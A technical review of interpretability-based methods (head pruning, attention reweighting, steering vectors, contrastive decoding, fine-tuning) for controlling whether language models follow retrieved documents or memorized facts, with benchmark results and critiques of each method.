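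Pruning can also remove abilities developers want to keep. When a prompt gave the right capital in one sentence and a false one in the next, GPT-2 XL chose the right capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different words suggested that it copied this answer from the first sentence instead of recalling it. Pruning the context heads might remove this ability to copy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how pruning affects a model's other abilities.

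### Why helpful edits can cancel out

PH3 scores heads one at a time but removes them together, which can backfire. In Gemma-2b, Li and colleagues found that removing ten heads that each helped when removed alone left the memory answer less likely than removing only the top three.

Their two-layer model shows how this can happen. Its second head depends on the first to copy. When copying dominates, removing either head weakens the context answer, so a method that tests them separately will classify both as context heads. But without the first head, the second only recalls the memorized fact. Pruning both therefore removes the answer that the edit was supposed to restore.

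### JuICE: saving outputs from an unedited run

JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", deals with this problem in two stages. The first looks for heads that help in several kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues tested four facts under three conditions: with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false passage. They scaled every head up and down and measured how the probability of the desired answer changed. They discarded any head that made this answer less likely in any condition, then kept the best 5 heads for scaling up and the best 5 for scaling down, or 10 of each in the larger models.

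The second stage runs the model twice on each prompt. The first run is unedited and saves the output $h^{(1)}$ of each selected head. In the second run, JuICE adds a scaled copy of the saved output to whatever the head now produces:

$$h' = h^{(2)} + \beta\, h^{(1)}$$

where $\beta$ is positive for one group of heads and negative for the other.

For example, suppose the second head in the unedited two-layer model adds 3 to London's logit and 1 to Paris's. After the first head is removed, it adds 0 to London and 2 to Paris. Pruning the second head would remove the 2 points for Paris. With $\beta = -1$, JuICE subtracts the head's saved output from its new output, so its net contribution is −3 to London and +1 to Paris. This still opposes the original copying but keeps some of the recall that emerges in the second run.

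The table compares JuICE with PH3 and with a version that selects heads the same way but scales them in a single run. The memory columns give accuracy after a false passage, averaged over the six categories of facts. The context columns give average accuracy on five tests where the model should follow the prompt.

| Method | Memory: Gemma-2b | Memory: Llama-2-7B | Memory: Llama-3-8B | Context: Gemma-2b | Context: Llama-2-7B | Context: Llama-3-8B |
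|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45.0 | 34.9 | 43.4 |
| Written instruction | 10.5 | 19.8 | 3.7 | 47.4 | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| PH3 | 42.4 | 54.5 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| Single-run version | 52.7 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| JuICE | 73.4 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

The second run adds between 11 and 21 percentage points in every column. In the memory results, heads found using only questions about capitals also worked for other facts, such as athletes' sports and company founders. When the false context was a single sentence, PH3 did nearly as well in Llama-2-7B, with 82.0% against 82.5%.

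The context averages are less convincing. Four of the five tests come from MemoTrap, where the model must give unusual completions, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". Li and colleagues selected the heads on MemoTrap's proverb-ending task, where accuracy then rose from 24.5% to 75.4% in Llama-3-8B. On NQ-Swap, the only test in which the model answers from a document, JuICE led the best alternative by less than two points in each of the three models in the table. In OLMo-7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2 1.6B, it trailed context-aware decoding by 11 to 24 points, so changing the final output would have worked better than editing the heads for a retrieval system built on those models.

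JuICE needs few examples to find the heads it scales, but it also uses a validation set to choose the scaling factors. Li and colleagues expect saving the outputs to slow the model only slightly and take some extra memory. However, two complete runs should take about twice the computation of one.

### AutoPASTA: raising attention to a key sentence

A developer can direct attention heads to the relevant part of a document instead of changing what they output. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called AutoPASTA. The model first picks out the sentence that best supports an answer. Because it may misquote the sentence, a small separate model finds the closest match in the document. The main model then answers the original question while selected heads attend more to the matched sentence. If the question takes several steps, the model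 picks a sentence for each step.

AutoPASTA subtracts $\log 100$ from the attention scores of all tokens outside the key sentence. After softmax, this has the same effect as dividing their weights by 100 and rescaling all the weights to sum to one. If the sentence originally had 10% of a head's attention, its new share is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 0.92$$

To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 questions with known answers. They first applied the method to all heads in one layer at a time, then tested individual heads in the best few layers. In Vicuna-7B, this took 224 evaluations instead of the 1,024 needed to test every head.

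The table gives the percentage of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct that exactly matched the reference answer. NQ is Natural Questions, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage.

| Method | 8B: NQ | 8B: HotpotQA | 70B: NQ | 70B: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 31.6 | 42.6 | 30.0 | 42.6 |
| Key sentence repeated in the prompt | 32.6 | 42.1 | 30.6 | 42.9 |
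| AutoPASTA, heads chosen on NQ | 33.5 | 52.0 | 40.5 | 58.3 |
| AutoPASTA, heads chosen on HotpotQA | 41.2 | 58.1 | 33.5 | 50.9 |

(The paper's text credits the score of 40.5 to the 8B model, but its results table gives it to the 70B model.)

Repeating the key sentence in the prompt hardly helped, so the improvement came from the change in attention. The choice of heads also mattered a great deal. Heads chosen on HotpotQA did better on both datasets in the 8B model, while heads chosen on NQ did better on both in the 70B model. Selecting heads on the type of question a system will face therefore doesn't guarantee finding the best ones.

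Finding the key sentence contributed less than the method's design suggests. When Zhang and colleagues raised attention to the whole document instead of just the key sentence, the 8B model scored 54.9% on HotpotQA, which was about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over the ordinary prompt. The documents in these tests contained the right answer. The results show that the model used its documents better, but not that it would follow a document that contradicts its memorized facts.

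### Focus directions

A head can also learn to attend more to documents without anyone marking a sentence for each prompt. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, only one of which was relevant. They ranked heads by how much each attended to that document while the model wrote its answer. Only 5 of the top 20 heads also ranked in the top 20 by Wu and colleagues' copying score.

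They first used the labels to raise or lower attention to the relevant document in the top 20 heads. Raising it increased accuracy from 59% to 92%, above the 85% the model achieved when given only the relevant document. Lowering it reduced accuracy to 32%, close to the 28% the model achieved with no relevant document. These few heads can therefore largely determine whether the model uses a document.

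To work without labels at run time, Zhu and colleagues trained two vectors for each head, called *focus directions*. They add one to the head's queries and the other to its keys:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\bigl((q_i + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j + \alpha d_K)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts $d_Q$ and $d_K$ to increase attention to the relevant document. At the best strength, $\alpha = 0.3$ in 20 heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, which is about a quarter of the improvement possible with labels. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

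Multiplying out the brackets suggests why the gain was limited. If we ignore the rotations that encode position, every term containing $d_K$ is the same for all tokens $j$ at a given position $i$, so softmax cancels it. This leaves a bonus of $\alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j$ for each token. Since the documents came before the question, their keys contain no information about what the question asks, and the bonus can't single out the relevant document. But it can reduce attention to the first token, which normally receives much of a head's attention, and so leave more for all the documents. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues observed that most of the additional attention came from the first token and that the irrelevant documents sometimes gained a little too.

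On HELMET, a broad benchmark for long texts, all four settings lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score at 64,000 tokens of input, while the best setting raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's by 0.7 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that focus directions could act as a switch between context and memory, but they did not test this.

### DySCO: updating attention at every step

The relevant part of a document can change as a model writes. *DySCO* shows this with a task in which the model traces a path through a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, but attention on it fell sharply, leaving the signal too weak.

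DySCO strengthens that signal before generating each new token. It runs the model as far as the middle layers, where the retrieval heads are, and averages their attention to each earlier token. To keep the scores stable, it combines this average with the scores from previous steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95% or 97.5% of the total score, up to 8,192 tokens, and runs the whole model, increasing every head's attention to those tokens.

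With 16,000 tokens of input, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task from 19% to 33%. Selecting the tokens with random heads gave only 20%, and selecting them just once, at the start, gave 23%. On LongBench v2, which requires reasoning over long, realistic texts, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 51.2% with 64,000 tokens. Random heads raised it to 47.0%, so almost half of the improvement did not depend on finding the right heads.

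DySCO adds only about 4% to 6% to the total computation when a model reads 128,000 tokens and writes 8,000, because most of the computation goes into reading. But it slows writing. The current version uses a slow implementation of attention, which limited Qwen3-8B to 3.6 tokens per second. The researchers estimate that a version compatible with FlashAttention, a faster implementation, would write 10.5 tokens per second, about 1.7 times slower than the unmodified model's 17.8.

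### Training with retrieval heads switched off

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use retrieval heads to create training data, so nobody has to intervene when the model runs. Their method, RetMask, finds the heads with the copying score and a needle test. The model then answers ordinary chat requests twice, once normally and once with those heads switched off. Training teaches it to prefer the normal response $y_w$ to the impaired one $y_l$, using direct preference optimization:

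$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities under the original model and the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.22 if the model makes the normal response twice as likely and the impaired one half as likely.

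With 128,000 tokens of input, RetMask raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's HELMET average from 46.4 to 48.7. The model's score for ranking passages rose from 13.7 to 18.2, and its score for writing with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, which is still very low. The improvement is surprising because the training requests averaged only 64 tokens and the responses 495. After training, the copying scores of the heads that RetMask had switched off rose by 0.051 on average, while those of other heads barely changed.

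Controls suggest that only part of the gain came from targeting retrieval heads. Switching off random heads to create the impaired responses raised the average to 47.0, and taking those responses from a smaller model raised it to 47.5. In Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the average from 44.7 to 45.6, slightly less than the 45.9 with random heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute this weaker effect to the model spreading copying across more heads, so that the remaining ones can compensate. RetMask also improved two Olmo-3-7B models at every text length.

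RetMask mostly preserved performance on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, with some small losses. Ma and Okazaki measured long-text abilities in general rather than knowledge conflicts. The earlier training method they consider closest to theirs also masks retrieval heads, but it aims to make long answers more faithful to their context.

### Data, running costs and direction

| Method | Data for setup | Extra work at run time | Can it favor memory? |
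|---|---|---|---|
| PH3 | About 200 labeled examples | None | Yes |
| JuICE | Four facts in three forms, plus a validation set | A second complete run | Yes |
| AutoPASTA | 1,000 questions with answers | Finding a key sentence | Not tested |
| Focus directions | About 1,300 questions with the relevant document marked | Adding two vectors per selected head | Suggested, not tested |
| DySCO | Labeled documents to find heads, plus synthetic tasks for tuning | Writing is about 1.7 times slower | Not tested |
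| RetMask | Needle tests and up to 294,000 response pairs, without human labels | None | Not tested |

The amounts of data aren't directly comparable. A developer can produce the prompts for PH3 and JuICE from a list of facts and a template, but marking the relevant document for thousands of real questions takes more work. RetMask needs no human labels, but it takes by far the most computation to set up because it has to generate all the responses and then train the model.

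PH3 and JuICE are the only methods here with evidence that they can favor either the context or memorized facts. A system needs that choice only if it must sometimes resist false text instead of always following its documents. Reweighting could in principle offer the same choice, since lowering attention to a document should make its answer easier to override. Ortu and colleagues got a similar effect with images.

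## How well these methods work beyond the tests they were built on

PH3, JuICE and most steering methods got their best results on prompts where a false statement contradicts a memorized fact. A retrieval system has to handle a wider mix of text. The model should use a passage that answers the question, even if it contradicts what the model remembers, and ignore irrelevant passages. This behavior also has to hold up with new wording and new tasks, and the method shouldn't damage the model's other abilities.

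High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses the documents it is given, because it may have memorized the answers. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore measures accuracy and, separately, how a model's answers change when the key evidence in the document changes.

### Contrastive decoding as a comparison

A method that edits a model's internals should at least beat methods that leave them alone. One obvious rival is a better prompt. Another is *contrastive decoding*, which changes only the final logits. The version in several earlier comparisons, context-aware decoding, comes from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). It runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

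$$z = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a document names London as the capital of France. With the document, London has a logit of 3 and Paris has 4, so the model still answers Paris. Without the document, London has 0 and Paris has 5. With $\alpha = 1$, London gets $2 \times 3 - 0 = 6$ and Paris gets $2 \times 4 - 5 = 3$, so the model answers London. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), which uses $\alpha = 0.9$, notes that running the model a second time, without the document, doubles the computation.

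The same arithmetic can cause errors when a passage is irrelevant. If a passage merely mentions London, raising London's logit to 2 and lowering Paris's to 4, the model would normally still answer Paris. After the adjustment, London's logit is 4 and Paris's is 3, so the model answers London.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) objects that methods of this kind presume a trustworthy document. Sometimes the document is right and memory is wrong, sometimes it is the other way around, and sometimes they agree and a strong adjustment only disrupts the text. The paper writes the existing methods in a common form:

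$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{without}}(y)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{with}}(y)^{\tau}$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ ignores the document, $\tau = 1$ is ordinary generation, and context-aware decoding uses $\tau = 1 + \alpha$.

Later versions of contrastive decoding adjust its strength as the model writes. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes AdaCAD as basing the strength on how much the predictions with and without the document differ. ACD, from *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024), starts from the prediction without the document and adds a weighted share of the change the document makes. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the model's first answer if a word-matching test finds support for it in the passage, and otherwise applies contrastive decoding. This test takes little compute, but it could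 presumably accept a wrong name that happens to appear in the passage.

### CUB: seven techniques on the same questions

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers seven techniques, counting PH3 as two because it can favor either the context or memorized facts. The models tested were GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Cohere's Command A, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each size with and without instruction training.

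| Technique | What it does | Setup cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains on relevant, conflicting, irrelevant and empty passages | High | Low |
| Prompting | Chooses among 12 prompts for each dataset | Low | Low |
| Multi-agent | Has the model check relevance and faithfulness, then correct itself | None | High |
| PH3, favoring context | Prunes memory heads | High | Low |
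| PH3, favoring memory | Prunes context heads | High | Low |
| COIECD | Contrastive decoding that looks for conflicts and acts on those | Medium | Medium |
| ACD | Contrastive decoding meant to resist irrelevant text | None | Medium |

The three datasets differ in how realistic they are. CounterFact has single-sentence statements, about 80% of them about capitals. Natural Questions has Wikipedia passages, with names substituted to create conflicts with memorized facts. Its irrelevant passages are hard to dismiss because each is the most relevant-looking other paragraph from the same article. DRUID has real claims and evidence from the internet, and the model must say whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Only about 17 of DRUID's 4,302 test items are irrelevant, so its scores for irrelevant text mean very little.

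When the passage is relevant or conflicting, a model scores 1 if it predicts the token the passage supports, and 0 otherwise. When the passage is irrelevant, the model scores 1 if it predicts the same token it would with no passage. The score measures whether the model uses the right source, not whether its answer is true. If the passage falsely states that The White Stripes originated in Bristol, a model scores 1 for answering Bristol. After an irrelevant sentence about Denmark, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer from Detroit to Michigan and scored 0, even though the band does come from Michigan.

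The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, before and after PH3 pruned heads to favor the context.

| Model | CounterFact, conflicting | CounterFact, irrelevant | Natural Questions, conflicting | DRUID, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 → 99.4 | 81.0 → 44.8 | 37.6 → 36.4 | 7.3 → 11.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5 → 89.7 | 91.5 → 62.4 | 43.9 → 46.3 | 9.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1 → 99.0 | 80.0 → 62.5 | 41.1 → 40.9 | 11.6 → 40.4 |
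| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.7 → 42.5 | 86.2 → 59.8 | 62.8 → 59.9 | 70.3 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 → 96.3 | 79.0 → 16.7 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.9 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 54.1 | 65.0 → 64.4 | 57.1 → 54.7 |

On CounterFact conflicts, PH3 brought three of the six models close to a perfect score, though Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached only 42.5. It also made every model much worse on irrelevant statements. On Natural Questions, the score for conflicting passages fell slightly in five of the six models. On DRUID, almost all the gains came from the two Qwen models without instruction training, and both became worse at using relevant evidence.

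Much of the success on CounterFact is probably due to a poor starting prompt. The default prompt for CounterFact had no instructions or examples, while those for the other two datasets had both. A better prompt alone put all 11 models above 92 on CounterFact conflicts and raised GPT-4.1 from 25.7 to 95.6. Hagström and colleagues ask whether some techniques work only when bad prompting caused the problem. That suspicion seems fair for PH3, and it also applies to many earlier conflict tests, which used bare prompts too.

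Pruning heads to favor memory did even less for its intended purpose. The average score on irrelevant text rose only from 83.7 to 84.1 on CounterFact and from 22.8 to 22.9 on Natural Questions. The same kind of pruning also cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on DRUID's relevant evidence from 87.8 to 3.1.

The other techniques also had trade-offs. ACD raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on irrelevant Natural Questions passages from 39.7 to 57.6, but lowered its score on conflicting ones from 66.7 to 56.1. On CounterFact conflicts, it lowered the same model's score from 77.6 to 2.3. Fine-tuning raised the overall Natural Questions score of all five models that had not been instruction-tuned, but lowered it for the three instruction-tuned Qwen models. No technique raised the average score across models and passage types much on Natural Questions or DRUID.

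Prompting was steadier, partly because in several cases it scored exactly the same as the unmodified model, which suggests that the search had picked the default prompt. The multi-agent method was also fairly stable and was the best at ignoring irrelevant text. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 52.2 to 76.0 on irrelevant Natural Questions passages but lowered it from 54.2 to 45.7 on conflicting ones.

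CUB provides limited evidence about internal methods. It tested only one, PH3, on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and paired each question with a single passage of ordinary length. About 14% of the Natural Questions passages labeled irrelevant may contain or hint at the answer. On the other hand, the techniques' settings could be tuned on validation examples from the same dataset, which a developer working with new documents may not have.

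### The wording of the question

A small change in the prompt can affect a model's answers more than an intervention does. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question-and-answer prompt as "Of course, the capital of … is" shifted how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points. For comparison, PH3 raised the average score on CounterFact conflicts by about 35 points.

Text unrelated to the question also had large effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B answered from the context from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the rate, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models. The effect of a long, persuasive passage therefore can't come entirely from its content, at least in Pythia.

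Larger models generally answered from memory more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and memory use across the 31 models. But post-training could outweigh size. Compared with their base versions, Ministral-3 Instruct models answered from memory 20.9 points more often, while the reasoning versions did so 5.0 points less often. For capitals alone, memory use rose 41.4 points in the Instruct models and fell 13.8 points in the reasoning versions. Post-training also lowered memory use by 12.7 points in Qwen3. These are some of the few results on reasoning models, which CUB left out, and they give no reason to expect reasoning models as a class to follow their documents more or less than other models do.

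Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing the prompt template shifts an unmodified model's preference between the answer in the context and the memorized one. They didn't test whether steering or pruning fails when the wording changes. But an edit that adds a fixed amount to the gap between the two answers' logits might flip the answer under one template and not under another, so a strength tuned on a single template is unlikely to be right for others.

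### Tasks that need memory

Following the context more closely is an improvement only if the task requires it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. They identified claims that each model accepted consistently across several phrasings, then supplied a passage that agreed with the claim, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One model, for example, accepted that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity, and the absurd one to a dance party.

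The models were Mistral-7B, two sizes each of OLMo2 and Qwen2.5, and GPT-5.2. Contradictions hardly affected copying a sentence from the passage, but they reduced accuracy when the models had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap on that task, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Contradictions also reduced accuracy when the models had to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge. On this task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on memory in one task and too much on the passage in another, so pushing it toward either source would help one task and hurt the other.

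Sun and colleagues saw this trade-off when they added an explanation of why the passage contradicted the model's belief. The explanation improved answers from the passage but harmed answers from memory. Repeating the passage several times improved answers from the passage at least as much and, in the detailed results, harmed answers from memory less.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also concludes that the task should determine whether a model relies on the document or on its memory. When the five models tested were given only a document that contradicted what they had memorized, they followed it at least 95% of the time in nearly every condition. The exception was Llama, which followed it 72% of the time for well-known facts. When models already follow documents this often, steering them toward the context can add little, and getting them to resist a bad document is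 the harder problem.

Knowledge conflicts can also distort the results when a language model grades the answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 50 free-text answers and compared its grades with people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o agreed with people at 0.79 and the people agreed with one another at 0.90. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache and the tested model repeated it, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Many studies of context faithfulness use a language model as the judge, and it may penalize faithful answers.

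### Steering vectors that work only on average

Another weakness of steering is that a vector can raise the rate of a behavior across a dataset but have no effect on many individual prompts, or the opposite effect on some. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality.

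The vector is the average difference in activations between paired answers, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs by $(1, 0)$ and another by $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the average is $(0.1, 0.3)$, which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either difference. Adding it moves the model mostly in a direction that matches neither difference. Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of activation were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a straight line often describes the behavior too simply.

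None of the 36 datasets tests knowledge conflicts, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is an old model. The explanation would still fit the poor transfer of authority directions between colors and materials. It also gives developers an easy check. Before using a vector to favor the context, they can measure whether the differences agree across the kinds of question and document the system will receive. Rewriting the training prompts is less likely to help, because the seven types of prompt Braun compared produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall.

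### Errors that researchers could detect but not correct

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal methods could fix mistakes in medical triage. The task was to identify which of 400 patient messages described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98.

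The correction attempts did much worse. The table shows how many missed hazards each method fixed and how many correct detections it spoiled. The model Steerling-8B passes information through a layer of named medical concepts, which researchers can adjust directly.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
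| Sparse-autoencoder features | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Correction direction at layer 22 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector at layer 23 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B had about the same effect as changing those linked to hazards. The two Qwen directions helped only at high strengths. At a strength of 1, each corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

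Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and fails to act on it. The evidence for this is weaker than the headline numbers. Physicians wrote half of the messages, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half came from real patients and contained only 12. A rule that labeled every physician-written message a hazard would catch 92% of the hazards and wrongly flag 27% of the harmless cases, for an AUC of

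$$0.5 + \frac{0.92 - 0.27}{2} \approx 0.83$$

The probe could therefore have gotten much of its score from detecting who wrote the message, just as ReDeEP could score well on RAGTruth by detecting the task.

Qwen's hazard detection rate, the other side of the gap, is also uncertain because it was measured with a keyword search. An improved search raised the rate from 45% to 73%, or by about 40 hazards. Roughly half of the 79 supposed misses may therefore have been correct answers in unexpected wording, with no error for any method to correct.

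The sparse autoencoder was also poorly tested. Basu and colleagues trained it on only the 400 messages, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, when only a few should be. The edits changed no output, even at double strength, which is odd because rebuilding an activation from a sparse autoencoder usually disturbs a model. The edits may not have reached the output as intended.

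Still, the weak effects of steering fit what Bae and colleagues found when they steered along the directions of their conflict probes.

### Closed models and false documents

CUB tested only prompting and the multi-agent method on Command A and the GPT-4.1 models, because the online services it used to run them don't expose the models' internals. Companies that make closed models can examine their own models' internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using sparse-autoencoder features and other internal tools to investigate the model's behavior before release.

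In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Anthropic later tested such tools by having one model read a transcript of another's behavior and predict whether a given change to the situation would alter that behavior. Some of the predicting models could also use one of three tools to query the other model's activations up to five times. Across two target models and three families of predictors, none of the tools improved predictions overall compared with reading the transcript alone. Anthropic had chosen these tools because they helped in earlier exercises on specially fine-tuned models, so this is another case where earlier success didn't carry over. The tools did help with some behaviors, but on others their output left out the relevant information.

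Access doesn't solve the problem of false documents. A model that relies more on its context will also repeat more of the errors in it. Sun and colleagues warn that such a model may also become easier to attack through prompt injection. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) notes that ordinary retrieval systems can already follow a retrieved text even when it contradicts the model's prior answer, because they generate directly from that text.

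Recent large models have this weakness even without steering. Luo and colleagues also tested their five models on realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document with a false claim. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that pointed out a problem fell from nearly 100% to about 25%, so the models mostly caught errors that a reader might have noticed anyway. Context steering could make this worse, since it stopped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from correcting the *Titanic* credit.

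### Where the methods are still useful

Fine-tuning has problems too. It lowered CUB's overall Natural Questions score in every instruction-tuned model that received it, and a developer can't easily undo it for one request. A steering vector takes little compute, and a developer can raise its strength when a user asks for a summary of a contract and set it to zero for a general question. This is an advantage over a permanent change because whether a model should use context or memorized facts depends on the task, but a better prompt is still the first thing to try.

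Fine-tuning, like greater size, can improve how well a model uses documents. In CUB, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.4 on Natural Questions, slightly above the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B at 61.2. This result comes from training rather than internal edits, but it shows that a smaller model can have abilities that its default behavior doesn't reveal. Ablation and patching can help explain why, for instance by testing whether the model answered wrongly because it failed to find the passage or because it overrode it.

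Monitoring requires less of these methods than control does. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag likely errors for a person to review, rather than having the model correct itself. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't change the answer. The probe would still need testing on the system's own documents, because hallucination detectors did badly on new data.

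A developer could also add a check before the intervention and steer towards the passage only if the model classifies it as relevant. In CUB's multi-agent results, GPT-4.1 recognized 95% of the relevant Natural Questions passages but only 47% of the irrelevant ones, so such a check might let through about half of the irrelevant passages. It can also reject relevant passages when they conflict with the model's memory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified only 11% of CounterFact's conflicting statements as relevant, and the reason models gave was often that the statement was false. The check would therefore block the passage in some of the cases where memory is out of date and the passage is most needed.
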